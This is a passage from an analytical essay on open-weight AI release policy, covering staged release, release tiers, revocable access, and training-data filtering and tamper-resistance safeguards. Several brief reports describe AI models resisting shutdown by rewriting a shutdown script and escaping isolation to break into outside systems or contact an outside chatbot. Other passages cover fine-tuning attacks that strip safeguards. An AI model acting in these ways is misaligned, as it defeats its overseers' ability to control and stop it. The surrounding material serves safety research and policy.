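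OpenAI was also limited to testing gpt-oss with the fine-tuning methods and tools available in 2025, and people can later apply better ones to the same weights. A result just below the limit is therefore not very reassuring for an open-weight model, and the developer needs to leave a margin for such improvements.

OpenAI asked outsiders to examine its method. One reviewer, the evaluation group METR (2025), looked at how the company tested whether fine-tuning could bring the model to High. METR did not assess the model's overall capabilities or "the merits of releasing its weights", and OpenAI made the release decision itself.

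### Release gates in company frameworks

DeepSeek published a summary of its risk policy on 3 December 2026. According to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), the company now requires one approval to offer a model as a hosted service and a separate one to publish its weights.

*DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (刘, 2026) reports that before DeepSeek publishes any model, it will test the model without the safeguards that protect its hosted service, because users who download the weights do not receive them. The tests cover cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The safeguards made a difference in an evaluation that DeepSeek had commissioned from the safety organisation Concordia AI. ChinaTechNews reports that in one test, a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 12% of the time with the company's filters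 active and 40% of the time without them.

In each area of risk, DeepSeek assigns the model to one of three tiers:

| Tier | The model's capability in that area | Condition for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | It passes the applicable safety assessments |
| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading hosted models | Further analysis of how close it comes to the company's red lines, strict safeguards and approval by an ethics committee |
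| L3 | At least equal to the leading hosted models | The committee's approval and a documented safety margin between the remaining risk and the red lines |

For example, if GLM-5.3 is still the best open-weight model at hacking, a new DeepSeek model that is better than GLM-5.3 but not as good as the best hosted models would be in L2. 程 (2026), in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*, adds that DeepSeek will not go ahead with any release whose remaining risk it judges unacceptable.

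The tiers largely test marginal risk, so risk can accumulate across releases. When any company publishes a stronger model, the boundary between L1 and L2 moves up, and a model that would have needed the committee's approval in January may not need it in June. The red lines could keep this from going too far if they stay fixed and the assessments for L1 models can detect a model that has crossed one.

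The US company Thinking Machines Lab, which published its open-weight Inkling models in 2026, uses a different kind of gate. Its *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) bases the decision on whether the model is safe and whether the "ecosystem" it will enter is ready. Under this approach, a developer could reasonably hold back a model with strong hacking abilities in March and publish the same model in September, once software companies had fixed the flaws it could exploit. The company says it aims to choose the most open option that the evidence supports.

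These frameworks address irreversibility more directly than ISO/IEC 42001 does, since they make publishing weights a separate decision with its own conditions. But companies write and apply them voluntarily. Özcan and colleagues noted in 2025 that Meta had released its most advanced open-weight models without publishing an assessment against its own safety framework. They added that Anthropic had identified potentially high chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks in its hosted model Opus 4, while DeepSeek's open-weight R1 scored higher on general benchmarks. The comparison shows how one company could publish a model that resembles one another company would keep hosted, though it does not show that R1 was equally dangerous, because general benchmarks do not measure those risks.

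### Who should have to prove what

Özcan and colleagues want developers to publish advanced models only when there is credible evidence that the developers can effectively reduce the risks. This puts the burden of proof on the developer. They argue that waiting for clear evidence of harm could be a serious mistake.

In *Responsibility follows control*, Buytaert puts the burden of proof on a government that wants to stop a release. He accepts that irreversibility is the strongest argument for restriction, and he would require developers to test their models. But he thinks a government should block publication only if it has clear evidence both that the model would make catastrophic harm (mass casualties or something comparably serious) much easier than existing tools do, and that blocking it would meaningfully reduce the danger. Otherwise he would allow publication and regulate each participant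 according to what it controls, much as governments regulate car makers, drivers and bars separately to reduce road deaths.

His second condition is persuasive because, as in the example with a rival, blocking a model achieves little if people can get an equal one elsewhere. He also worries that only the largest companies could satisfy strict rules, which would protect them from competition without necessarily making anyone safer.

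His first condition is harder to defend if "clear evidence" means the danger must be more likely than not. In the worked example, opening a model is better than never releasing it only if *p* is below about 17%. A government that needed to be 75% sure before acting would have to allow a model with a 50% chance of being hazardous, even though publishing it would have an expected value of −40. If the harm were 12 per period instead of 60, the limit would be about 83%, and a 75% standard would be reasonable. The greater the possible harm, the less evidence should be needed to justify caution, but Buytaert demands extraordinary evidence where the harm would be greatest.

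Strict gates also have a drawback, because most models that lack proof of safety may be harmless. For 100 models, each with a 5% chance of being hazardous, publishing all of them now has an expected value of 1,400 under the original numbers. Hosting each for one period and then publishing the safe ones is worth 1,350, and keeping the safe ones hosted permanently is worth 1,065. If the chance of a hazard is 10%, the values are 800, 1,000 and 730, respectively.

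An unnecessary temporary delay does little harm, much less than an unnecessary permanent ban, and the developer can correct it by publishing the weights later. This suggests that a government or developer should need less evidence to delay a release than to prevent it altogether.

The dispute is partly about who makes the decision. A developer might reasonably hold back its own model because of a 10% risk, even if a government should need stronger evidence before forcing it to do so. But leaving the decision to developers works only if they give proper weight to harm to other people. In *Our position on open-weights models*, Amodei (2026) denies that Anthropic has ever advocated a ban on open weights. He and Buytaert both accept that developers should test capable models, but they could still disagree about what to do when the tests are inconclusive.

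DeepSeek's policy sets the burden of proof according to a model's capability. An L1 model can go ahead after the standard assessments, but for an L3 model the company must show an adequate safety margin. This is a sensible alternative to presuming that all models are safe or that all are dangerous. However, the ethics committee consists of DeepSeek's own managers and staff, with outside experts invited only when necessary, and the company records the L3 margin internally. Unless it publishes those records, nobody outside can check whether it has met its own requirement.

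## Releasing a model in stages

In a staged release, a developer that is unsure about publishing a model's weights widens access step by step and decides before each step whether to continue. The plan-do-check-act cycle can work normally while the developer still hosts the model. But the last step, publishing the weights, exposes the model to people and changes that the earlier steps may never have covered.

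### Six steps from internal use to public weights

| Step | What the developer can observe | What it can reverse | Who has no access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Everything its staff do with the model | Almost everything, unless the model affects outside systems | Everyone outside the company |
| Selected testers | The testers' requests and reports | Access, almost immediately | Anyone the developer did not choose |
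| Hosted access | Requests from a much wider public | Access and the model's behaviour | People who must keep their data private or work offline |
| Hosted fine-tuning | The training data that customers supply, and how the altered models behave | Access, including to the altered models | Researchers who need to examine the weights |
| Weights for vetted holders | What the holders report | Further supply, and existing copies if every holder cooperates | People without the right credentials or secure computers |
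| Public weights | Published variants, outside research and public discussion | Further supply from its own page | People without suitable hardware |

A developer doesn't have to use every step. It loses most of its control when the weights first leave its computers, even if only a few vetted people receive them, as Meta found with LLaMA. Suppose each holder has a 0.5% chance of leaking the weights in a year. With 20 holders, the chance of at least one leak is about 10%, and with 200 it is 63%.

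Hosted fine-tuning is the only step that lets the public alter a model while the developer can still withdraw it. Casper and colleagues note that a developer using this step as a trial would usually let customers train on harmful data, to see realistic misuse. They infer that malicious customers would have little reason to disguise their data, which seems too optimistic. A developer that sees the misuse may decide not to publish the weights, so customers who want the weights have a good reason to disguise harmful data.

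### GPT-2 in 2019

The best-known staged release was OpenAI's GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) explains that OpenAI feared people would use it to write fake news, impersonate others in emails and automate abuse on social media. The company had trained four sizes and expected the larger ones to write more reliably. It published the smallest, with 124 million weights, in February 2019, followed by versions with 355 million in May, 774 million in August and 1.5 billion in November.

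OpenAI spaced out the releases to give itself time to study each version before publishing the next, and to give everyone else time to prepare. In May, it also published sample outputs from all four sizes so that researchers could build tools to detect machine-written text. Four outside institutions studied the model, some under a legal agreement that let them hold the weights and some through a secure interface.

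In November, OpenAI reported the results of a survey by Cornell University researchers, who asked people to rate how credible GPT-2's writing was. The 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07 out of 10, the 774-million version 6.72 and the largest 6.91. OpenAI treated the small final increase as a reason to publish the largest version, judging marginal risk against its own previous release. Measured from the 355-million version, released in May, the increase was more than four times as large.

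Another partner, the Middlebury Institute, fine-tuned GPT-2 to produce propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism. OpenAI's detector caught about 95% of the largest version's text, a rate the company considered too low to rely on alone. OpenAI published the detector even though it acknowledged that this would help people evade it.

OpenAI also monitored websites and forums where people organise disinformation and abuse. It found some talk of misusing GPT-2, mostly from people with little technical skill, but no one building a working tool. The talk had declined by mid-May. Solaiman and colleagues admit that this method can miss governments and sophisticated criminals, who had the most resources to misuse the model.

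Other developers soon caught up. By August, OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and the chip company Nvidia had trained a model with 8.3 billion weights. A student in Munich built a replica but decided not to publish it, while students at Brown University published a similar model, partly to show that they could. OpenAI completed its staged release in November partly to give other developers a full example of one.

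The example is hard to judge. The delay gave researchers nine months to study the model, but GPT-2 was too weak to do much damage, so the lack of a disaster is poor evidence that staging prevented one. Each stage was also irreversible. If researchers had discovered a serious misuse of the 355-million-parameter version in June, OpenAI could have withheld the larger versions but could not have retrieved that one. Releasing a model in order of size helps only if the smaller versions reveal the problem while it is still mild.

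### Solaiman's scale

Irene Solaiman, who was lead author on the GPT-2 report, later set out a general scale of six release levels in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023): fully closed, gradual or staged, hosted, available through a cloud service or API, downloadable, and fully open, which includes the training data. At most levels, the developer can also choose whether to admit everyone or only approved users. As a model becomes more open, outsiders can study it more thoroughly, but the developer has less control over its risks.

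Staged release fits awkwardly into this list because it is a way of moving from one level to another. The move can also happen before the developer is ready. In 2022 Stability AI first hosted its image model Stable Diffusion and planned to publish the weights later, but they leaked after 12 days. Solaiman considers approved-user downloads unreliable for a similar reason, since researchers share files with each other, though the approval process still deters some people.

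Since then, the stages have become much shorter. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) compares the time between announcing a model and publishing its weights. It was 264 days for the largest GPT-2 but only 11 days for Moonshot's Kimi K3, which was available as a hosted model in the meantime. Llama 3.1, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss had no gap. Eleven days is long enough to notice a fault that ordinary users constantly run into, as OpenAI did within days of its GPT-4o update. It is too short for the research Solaiman had in mind, which she expected to take weeks, months or sometimes years. Moonshot may not have intended the gap as a safety test.

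Availability is only part of access. *Beyond Release* (2025), a follow-up by Solaiman and others, also considers the resources needed to run a model, how easy it is to use and how useful it is. Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised chips for running Kimi K3, so a small hospital could download the weights but be unable to run them. Access can widen later without any decision by the developer, for instance when someone makes a smaller version or a hosting company cuts its prices. A developer that judges a release safe because few people can run the model is relying on a condition it does not control.

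### OpenAI's reviews between stages

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, divides a model's life into research, use by staff and release to the public. Before a model moves to the next stage, it must pass a safety review that also covers its safeguards, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

OpenAI relies on different safeguards at each stage. During research, it keeps models cut off from the internet and monitors them, because it does not yet trust their training alone to prevent harm. When staff use a model for ordinary work, they give it access to the internet and to the company's internal messages and source code. OpenAI calls this a major change in risk. Before allowing it, the company tests whether the model evades security restrictions. It also replays records of past programming work to see how the model behaves.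 After public release, OpenAI also investigates suspicious patterns across users' accounts.

OpenAI required an evaluation of its Astra model's alignment (how well the model does what its developers intend) before staff could use it more widely. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that both OpenAI and Anthropic have released some models to selected partners before the public.

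OpenAI tightened its rules because a model had already done damage during research. In July 2026 an unreleased model escaped its isolation during a security test and broke into Hugging Face's systems. On 20 September an agent in training exploited a fault in the network settings to send questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but stopping the work took two and a half hours. The company says it can now stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. Internal use is therefore the most reversible step only if the model stays isolated.

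The public stage depends on OpenAI still hosting the model, since OpenAI could not investigate accounts otherwise. A developer of open-weight models would need another review after this stage, like the separate approval DeepSeek now requires before publishing weights.

### Tiers for different models

Some proposals would stop certain models before the last step. Özcan and colleagues would let developers publish most models openly. If a model exceeded a safety threshold but offered clear scientific benefits, only researchers with verified credentials could download it. Others could experiment with it in a sandbox, a controlled environment that doesn't let them download the weights. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, a shorter article by Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel, adds that developers might limit such weights to approved uses.

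Their precedents are medical databases such as UK Biobank, which gives approved researchers access to people's genetic and health data. The comparison is reasonable, because nobody can take back leaked health records either. But far more people could use a leaked model than a leaked set of genomes, so more people would try to get one. Özcan and colleagues accept that vetting and monitoring would need continuing investment, and that some future models might be too dangerous for any tier of open release.

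### The EU's step-by-step rule for modified organisms

The EU has long taken a similar approach to genetically modified organisms, which can reproduce and spread outdoors. Under the step-by-step principle in Directive 2001/18/EC, a developer reduces containment and increases the scale of release gradually, and only if its assessment of the earlier steps shows that the next one is safe enough. A company with a new type of maize would begin in a laboratory and greenhouse, then ask a national authority for permission to run a field trial. To sell the seed, it would need a separate authorisation, which lasts at most ten years before renewal and requires the company to monitor the crop.

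Unlike most AI models released in stages, the maize stays at its current stage if the evidence is inconclusive. When OpenAI published the 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 in August 2019, for example, it planned to publish the largest version within a few months unless its partners' findings or misuse of the model changed its mind. A public authority decides whether the maize may move to the next stage, whereas AI developers usually decide for themselves.

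A field trial is probably better evidence about a crop than a hosted trial is about an open-weight model. The maize in the trial is the same organism that farmers will later plant, and it grows in similar conditions. People who download a model can change it into something the trial never tested.

Modified genes can escape from either kind of trial. In 2003, pollen from modified grass growing in the US state of Oregon fertilised other plants up to 21 kilometres away, before the grass had approval for sale. The EU's approach has also badly hurt developers, since European farmers grow almost no modified crops. Political opposition explains much of that, but the EU's experience still shows how requiring evidence at every step can come close to a ban.

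### How much a stage can prove

A trial with no incidents cannot show that a model never causes them, but it can put a limit on how often. Suppose each use of a model has the same small chance *p* of causing an incident, independently of every other use. The chance of seeing no incidents in *n* uses is:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

If *p* is about 3/*n*, this chance is 5%. A developer that sees no incidents can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

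For a trial with 100,000 uses, the limit is 3 ÷ 100,000, or 0.003%. If people then use the published model 50 million times a month, that rate would allow up to 1,500 incidents a month. To lower the limit to one a month, the developer would need 150 million uses without an incident. Evidence of this kind may be good enough for a fault that occasionally wastes a few hours of someone's time, but it is almost useless for assessing a fault that could kill thousands of people at once.

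The limit also holds only if the developer notices every incident. If the developer notices only one in four, the limit rises from 3/*n* to 12/*n*, or 0.012% in this example.

In practice, the uses are not independent. Suppose 500 testers each use the model 200 times, mostly for similar tasks. A standard approximation from survey statistics is to divide the number of uses by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of uses per tester and *ρ* measures how alike one tester's uses are, from 0 (no more alike than uses by different testers) to 1 (identical). If *ρ* is 0.1, the divisor is 20.9, so the 100,000 uses provide about as much information as 4,800 independent ones. The limit rises to 0.063%, about 21 times the original. If each tester's uses are identical, the trial has only 500 independent observations and the limit is 0.6%.

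Recording more uses would fix that problem, but it would not draw in people who intend to misuse the model. The developer can record what they do in a hosted trial and block them, so they lose little by waiting if they expect the weights to be public in two months. The developer could then record 100,000 harmless uses even if hundreds of people planned to misuse the model as soon as they could download it. Keeping the publication date uncertain would make waiting less attractive, but someone planning a serious attack might wait anyway.

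A hosted trial also provides little evidence of what the model could do without its safeguards. Petropoulos and colleagues report that after OpenAI published gpt-oss, hundreds of versions appeared with the safeguards deliberately removed. Results from the 100,000 uses would not apply to versions like these.

Hosted fine-tuning covers part of this gap, but it normally offers only the kinds of training the developer supports. The UK AI Security Institute therefore ranks full-access audits as one of the two most important measures for open-weight models. Auditors who can alter the weights, as OpenAI's researchers did with gpt-oss, can test malicious changes before a malicious user makes them.

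### Access that the developer can revoke

Some researchers hope to let people run a model's weights on their own machines while the developer keeps the ability to withdraw them. In one approach, the developer encrypts the weights, and a secure area inside an approved computer decrypts them only while the model is running. The computer's owner is not supposed to be able to read that area. The developer could also issue a licence that expires after a month, so that the computer needs a new key to keep running the model.

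If expiring licences worked, they would restore much of what a developer gives up by publishing weights. In the earlier example, a fault does one unit of harm a month for three years, and the developer discovers it after two months. If the licences ran out at a steady rate over the following month, the total harm would be 2.5 units instead of 36. An expiring licence would also meet the conditions that make over-the-air car repairs possible.

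Each proposal depends on assumptions that may not hold:

| Proposal | What it must assume | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Secure hardware | Owners cannot extract the weights from their own machines | Owners have physical access and plenty of time |
| Expiring licences | Machines cannot run without renewal, and the developer stays in business | An outage or bankruptcy could stop a hospital's system |
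| Splitting the model between the user's machine and the developer's | Users cannot rebuild the part they do not have | Small hidden parts are easy to reconstruct, and communication slows the model down |
| Homomorphic encryption, which allows calculations on data without decrypting it | It works fast enough for large models | Current systems can practically handle only tens of millions of weights |

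The first assumption already looks doubtful. In October 2025 researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that extracted secret keys from the secure areas of Intel and AMD server chips with equipment costing less than $1,000. It requires physical access to the machine, which the holder of a licensed copy would have. *Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free* (2025) argues that secure hardware cannot limit what people do with a working copy of a model once it leaves that hardware, and proposes building a lock into the model itself. The lock would help only if users could not remove it with further training.

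Other proposals tie a model more closely to a particular machine. *Separating Intelligence from Inference* (2026) suggests licences bound to a single device, so that nobody could use the same weights on another. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) describes a more extreme option, in which a manufacturer builds the weights permanently into a chip. The weights would then be much harder to copy, but also impossible to update. If the model had a dangerous fault, the manufacturer would have to recall the chips, which would involve the same difficulties as recalling a heater.

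Under any of these schemes, one successful extraction of the weights would amount to an ordinary leak. Revocation would therefore work much better for accidental faults than for deliberate misuse. A hospital would let its licence expire, while a criminal would look for an extracted copy. Revocation would also remove some of the reasons for having open weights, such as permanence and independent research. Casper and colleagues think that hardware locking and homomorphic encryption would at best suit niche uses. They treat both as possible steps towards an open release, because a model that users cannot run independently does not really have open weights.

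### Who gets early access

Every stage before the weights are public restricts access, and vetting tends to favour established organisations. A bank can provide security certificates, references and a lawyer to negotiate the contract, while a start-up with three employees may have none of these. OpenAI's four partners for GPT-2 were all American research institutions, and the agreements took extensive negotiation. Solaiman warns that letting developers decide who may use their models adds to the concentration of power that openness is supposed to reduce.

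Early access can also be worth a lot of money. If selected companies get a model three months before everyone else, their head start is about as long as the average lag between the best hosted and open-weight models. The developer may prefer testers who are unlikely to embarrass it, and testers who want to be invited back have a reason to keep quiet about what they find.

*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposes that a neutral board choose who receives early access. This would cover a wider range of uses and reassure testers that they would not lose access for publishing unflattering results. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) puts regulators in charge of access, with tiers based on what people want to do with a model. But regulators have biases too. When the US government began restoring access to Mythos 5 in June 2026, it started with a set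 of American organisations.

For hosted trials, a simpler remedy would be to choose some testers by lottery from everyone who meets basic security conditions. Small firms would get a fair chance, and the developer would get better evidence because the testers would be more like the model's eventual users. A lottery would be much riskier for downloads, because a single careless recipient could release the weights to everyone.

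## Safeguards built into the weights before release

Once people can download a model's weights, every copy carries only the safeguards built into the weights. A developer can publish a filter alongside the model, and the UK AI Security Institute considers such filters useful for preventing accidents, stopping unskilled misuse and giving companies something to build into their products. But anyone who runs the model can switch the filter off, and if it turns out to be weak, the developer cannot make people install a better one. A safeguard for open weights therefore has to work on the day of release and keep working against whatever people try later.

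Most developers train their finished models to refuse dangerous requests. People who have the weights can easily remove this training, because it mainly changes how a model responds and leaves its knowledge in place. As stronger safeguards, researchers have tried keeping dangerous knowledge out of the training data and altering the finished model so that further training cannot easily restore the knowledge or behaviour.

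### Filtering the training data

A language model gains most of its knowledge during pretraining, the first phase of training, in which it learns from a large collection of text. If the developer removes the documents about a dangerous subject beforehand, an attacker has to teach the model that subject instead of just uncovering what it already knows.

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this on knowledge related to biological weapons. (Kyle O'Brien, the lead author, is not the O'Brien who co-wrote *Deployment corrections*.) The paper measured this knowledge with public exam-style questions on subjects such as dual-use virology, which can serve both medicine and weapons. The answers are harmless in themselves, but a model that gets them right can probably supply more dangerous information too.

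Their filter had two stages. A simple program searched each document for words on a blocklist and let through the roughly 92% that contained few or none. A small language model, trained partly on examples that experts had labelled, then classified the rest. This second stage used an estimated 0.83% as much computing as training the main model. A stricter version skipped the second stage and removed every document the blocklist had caught, between 8% and 10% of the total.

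The researchers trained several models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens each, some on filtered text and some on unfiltered. The models trained on filtered text did about as well as the others on unrelated subjects, but no better than chance on the harder form of the biology test, in which a model could not compare the possible answers.

The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by training the filtered models for up to 10,000 steps (a step is one adjustment of the weights) on about 300 million tokens of text related to biological threats. The models still resisted this training, and by this measure filtering was more than ten times as durable as the best defences that developers add after pretraining. Filtering also survived further training on ordinary encyclopaedia articles, which quickly disabled the main rival defence. This matters because fine-tuning can otherwise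 weaken safeguards by accident.

O'Brien and colleagues do not consider 10,000 training steps a high barrier, since they took only about 17 hours on two data-centre chips. They think an attacker would have more trouble finding good text to train on. The public question set and its accompanying documents cost more than $200,000 to make, and genuinely dangerous material would probably be harder to obtain, though nobody knows how much this would hold an attacker back.

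Filtering also failed in two ways. First, the filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied to them, and they answered questions well when the researchers gave them a passage containing the answer. Circuit breaking, which disrupts a model's internal processing of dangerous text, prevented this. Second, no combination of defences held once the researchers both fine-tuned the model and supplied the passage. The researchers point out that a person who can find the passage could read it without the model's help. This holds for simple facts, but a beginner might still need a model to explain a difficult paper.

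Filtering is also a poor way to prevent harmful tendencies, such as producing abuse or going along with harmful requests. Other researchers who filtered out toxic text found that their models were sometimes easier to manipulate. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a model needs precise facts, found in a small share of documents, to help with virology, but needs no special knowledge to be abusive.

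Training the filtered models on documents containing false information about biological threats did not work either. It often raised their scores on the biology test, perhaps because it made them familiar with the subject's vocabulary.

### Why other studies of filtering differ

Several other attempts at filtering have been less successful. Casper and colleagues note that filtering made little difference in OpenAI's worst-case assessment of gpt-oss, and that another study had poor results with narrow scientific topics. They conclude that filtering works better when it removes a whole field of science. A more precise conclusion is hard to draw because developers rarely publish how much text they removed or how they chose it.

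One reason for failure may be that dangerous sentences often appear in otherwise harmless documents. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens instead of whole documents. They used medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject and tried to preserve the model's knowledge of biology. After token filtering, their largest model, with 1.8 billion weights, predicted medical text only as well as a model trained on unfiltered data with about 1/7,000 of the computing. With document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30.

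Both methods worked better on larger models, at least up to that size. But Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse, because a very capable model might learn a subject from the few passages a filter misses.

The most discouraging figures for filtering come from *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026), which also tested it on medicine. Glarou and Jaggi removed the most medical documents, which made up 20% of the training text, and trained a model with about one billion weights on the rest. After further training on only 100,000 tokens of medical articles, the model predicted such articles as well as one trained on all the text. O'Brien and colleagues had used 3,000 times as much text for further training without undoing their filter.

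Three differences between the studies may explain most of the gap between their results. Glarou and Jaggi measured how well a model predicts the wording of medical articles, while O'Brien and colleagues asked factual questions. A model can probably pick up the articles' style and vocabulary long before it learns many facts. Glarou and Jaggi's models had learned from only about 20 billion tokens, so even the unfiltered one cannot have known much medicine, and the filtered one had little to catch up on. Medicine is also a much broader subject than biological weapons, so a filter is likely to miss more of it. Neither group tested the other's models, so this explanation is unconfirmed, and neither figure is a reliable estimate for a leading open-weight model.

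### Unlearning and tamper-resistant training

Filtering has to happen before pretraining, so it cannot help a developer that already has a finished model. Unlearning is further training meant to erase a chosen subject from such a model. One common method adjusts the weights so that text about the subject produces meaningless internal signals, while other text produces the same signals as before.

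Unlearning can make a model appear to know very little about a subject, but the effect is easy to reverse. In Rathi and Radford's largest models, reversing unlearning took one-thirteenth as much medical text as reversing token filtering, probably because unlearning blocks the model's access to the knowledge without removing it.

*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) proposes a way to remove knowledge that unlearning only hides. After unlearning, the developer trains a new model, starting from random weights, to imitate the old model's outputs. The new model can learn only what the old one still shows, so the hidden knowledge should not carry over. According to Rathi and Radford, this can match a model that learned only from harmless data. But the new model needed as many training steps as the original, which would be very expensive for a leading model. O'Brien and colleagues also note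 that the experiments went no further than models with 500 million weights and attacks of 500 steps.

In tamper-resistant training, the developer assumes that someone will try to retrain the model for harmful purposes and prepares it to resist. One approach is to repeatedly simulate a short attack during training and adjust the weights so that the same attack would achieve less. Another is to link harmful behaviour to general ability, so that training the model to be harmful also makes it useless.

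The best recent tests of these defences are discouraging. *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) reviewed fifteen defences and tested six of them on four models with seven to eight billion weights. In all 72 trials, the defended model was more harmful after the attack than at release. On one model, the strongest version of the attack left the defended copies almost exactly as harmful as an undefended one. The paper attributes these results to each defence preparing a model for an attack of limited length, while a real attacker can keep going.

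One defence did keep harmful behaviour low on one model throughout the attack, but it also made the model much less capable. Before the attack, the defended model scored 42.5% on a set of general tests, compared with 66.4% for the undefended version.

In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) found much the same across 21 open-weight models, five of which had published defences. They could make every model comply with harmful requests while keeping at least 90% of its score on a general knowledge test. The most effective defence reduced the worst result only slightly, and the model with this defence scored about 18% on the general knowledge test, compared with 45% without it. The experiments covered refusal-based safeguards, so the results do not apply to filtering.

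Glarou and Jaggi had more success by starting earlier. While training a model on filtered text, they interrupted the process every 50 steps to push the model away from predicting some of the medical documents they had removed. They then measured how much medical text it took to bring each model level with one trained on everything:

| Method, in a model with about one billion weights | Medical tokens needed to undo it | Compared with document filtering |
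|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 100,000 | 1× |
| Document filtering, then unlearning | 150,000 | 1.5× |
| Token filtering | 230,000 | 2.2× |
| Document filtering with suppression during pretraining | 2,090,000 | 20× |

The advantage of suppression grew with model size, from threefold in the smallest model to 20-fold in the largest. That is encouraging, but two million tokens is only about 1.5 million words, or 0.01% of the model's training text. Developers could also combine methods. O'Brien and colleagues found that filtering and circuit breaking together resisted a wider range of attacks than either did alone.

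Casper and colleagues examined the documentation of ten of the most downloaded open-weight model families from 2025. The developers of six families mentioned choosing training data for safety, often in a few sentences, and none mentioned tamper-resistant training. Some developers may have used these methods without saying so.

### What a test of tamper resistance should report

A claim that a model "resists tampering" means little unless the developer also reports how much training, data, computing and expertise the testers were allowed. Zloczower and colleagues recommend measuring a model repeatedly as the attack continues, and running the same attack on an undefended model for comparison. A single result after 500 steps does not show whether the defence would have failed at 600. Hossain and colleagues tried dozens of settings for each attack and kept the most harmful result, since an attacker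 would do the same.

Only one person has to put in the effort to remove a safeguard from open weights, because others can then use the altered model. If 1,000 people try and only one succeeds, the other 999 can download the result if that person publishes it. A developer should therefore test against the most capable person who is likely to share the altered model, not the average attacker. The safeguard can still be worthwhile, because some capable attackers would keep their work secret and websites may remove altered copies.

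The report should also explain which harm the testers measured. A model may agree to help with a weapon without knowing how, or refuse to discuss viruses it knows a lot about. Tests of knowledge can also mislead. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on the original biology test, compared with 25% for random guessing. They removed questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone.

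Finally, testers need to measure how much useful ability the model loses from both the defence and the attack. When Hossain and colleagues ignored this, some altered models seemed very harmful but had lost most of their competence. One fell from 59% to 18% on the general knowledge test and would probably have been little use to a criminal. Testers can also make the opposite mistake of praising a defence that makes a model safe by making it bad at everything.

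Even a thorough test shows only that the attacks tried, with the effort allowed, did not succeed. Researchers have overturned the published results for two defences by making small changes to the original tests. Attackers can also return to the same weights later with better methods, cheaper computing or new data. A developer should treat a good result as evidence that weakens over time, and should decide before publishing whether the release would still be acceptable if the safeguard failed in two years.

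### Tracing a model and its variants

Provenance methods help people work out which model they are looking at and how someone has changed it. Casper and colleagues describe three approaches:

- **Watermarking.** The developer hides a recognisable pattern in the weights or in the model's behaviour. Common changes such as fine-tuning, merging or compressing a model can make it undetectable.
- **Heritage inference.** Researchers compare the weights of two models to determine whether one descends from the other. This works without any preparation by the developer, but it is harder when a model has several parents or a different internal design.
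- **Proof of training.** The developer produces a cryptographic record showing, for example, that it left certain data out of training. For large models this currently takes far too much computing.

Heritage inference would have helped in the earlier example of an email model that leaked passwords. The developer could identify exact copies of the faulty file but not the versions that people had fine-tuned. With a reliable test of descent, a site such as Hugging Face could search for those versions, stop distributing them and warn their owners. It could search the same way for copies whose safeguards had been deliberately weakened.

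The test would have to be very accurate. Suppose a site hosts a million models, of which 500 descend from the faulty one. A test that detects 95% of descendants and wrongly flags 0.1% of other models would find 475 of the 500, but it would also flag about 1,000 unrelated models. The site would need to check each result before removing anything. Comparing each model with a single faulty one is much easier than comparing every pair of models on a large site, which is impractical at present.

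The UK AI Security Institute compares these methods to fingerprinting in criminal investigations, where fingerprints are useful even though a careful criminal can avoid leaving them. In the plan-do-check-act cycle, the methods improve the "check" step by showing where a model has spread, but they help little with the "act" step because they cannot find copies on private computers or change the copies they do find.

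### The cost to legitimate users

A safeguard that removes knowledge from a model removes it for all users. Combining filtering and suppression made Glarou and Jaggi's largest model worse at biology as well as medicine, although error on biology questions rose only about a seventh as much. Performance on other subjects fell much less. Real safeguards would most hinder people who work close to the dangerous subject, such as vaccine researchers who need a model that can answer questions about how viruses spread.

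Filtering a model's training data can also make the model unreliable. When asked about dry lips, one of Rathi and Radford's filtered models listed cancer and heart disease as possible causes, which could frighten someone who used the model without knowing what had been filtered out. The developer can train a filtered model to decline such questions, but success depended on the filtering method. Models trained on data with individual tokens removed learned to refuse medical questions about twice as often as an unfiltered model did, without refusing many other questions. The model trained on data with whole documents removed refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

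A laboratory could try to retrain the model on the missing subject, but an attacker would do the same thing, so the better the weights resist retraining, the harder it becomes for both. Rathi and Radford suggest publishing a filtered model and giving trusted users access to a complete one. The developer could make the complete version by training the filtered model on the missing data, without starting from scratch. This would suit a university laboratory that can use a hosted service, but not a hospital that needs the full model on its own computers for privacy.

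In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel acknowledge the criticism that built-in safeguards either weaken useful abilities or do not last, but consider it too early to dismiss such safeguards. Progress may depend on who pays for them. Casper and colleagues observe that companies currently have little incentive to develop strong safeguards for open models. A developer that filters its data bears the cost, while most of the benefit goes to others.

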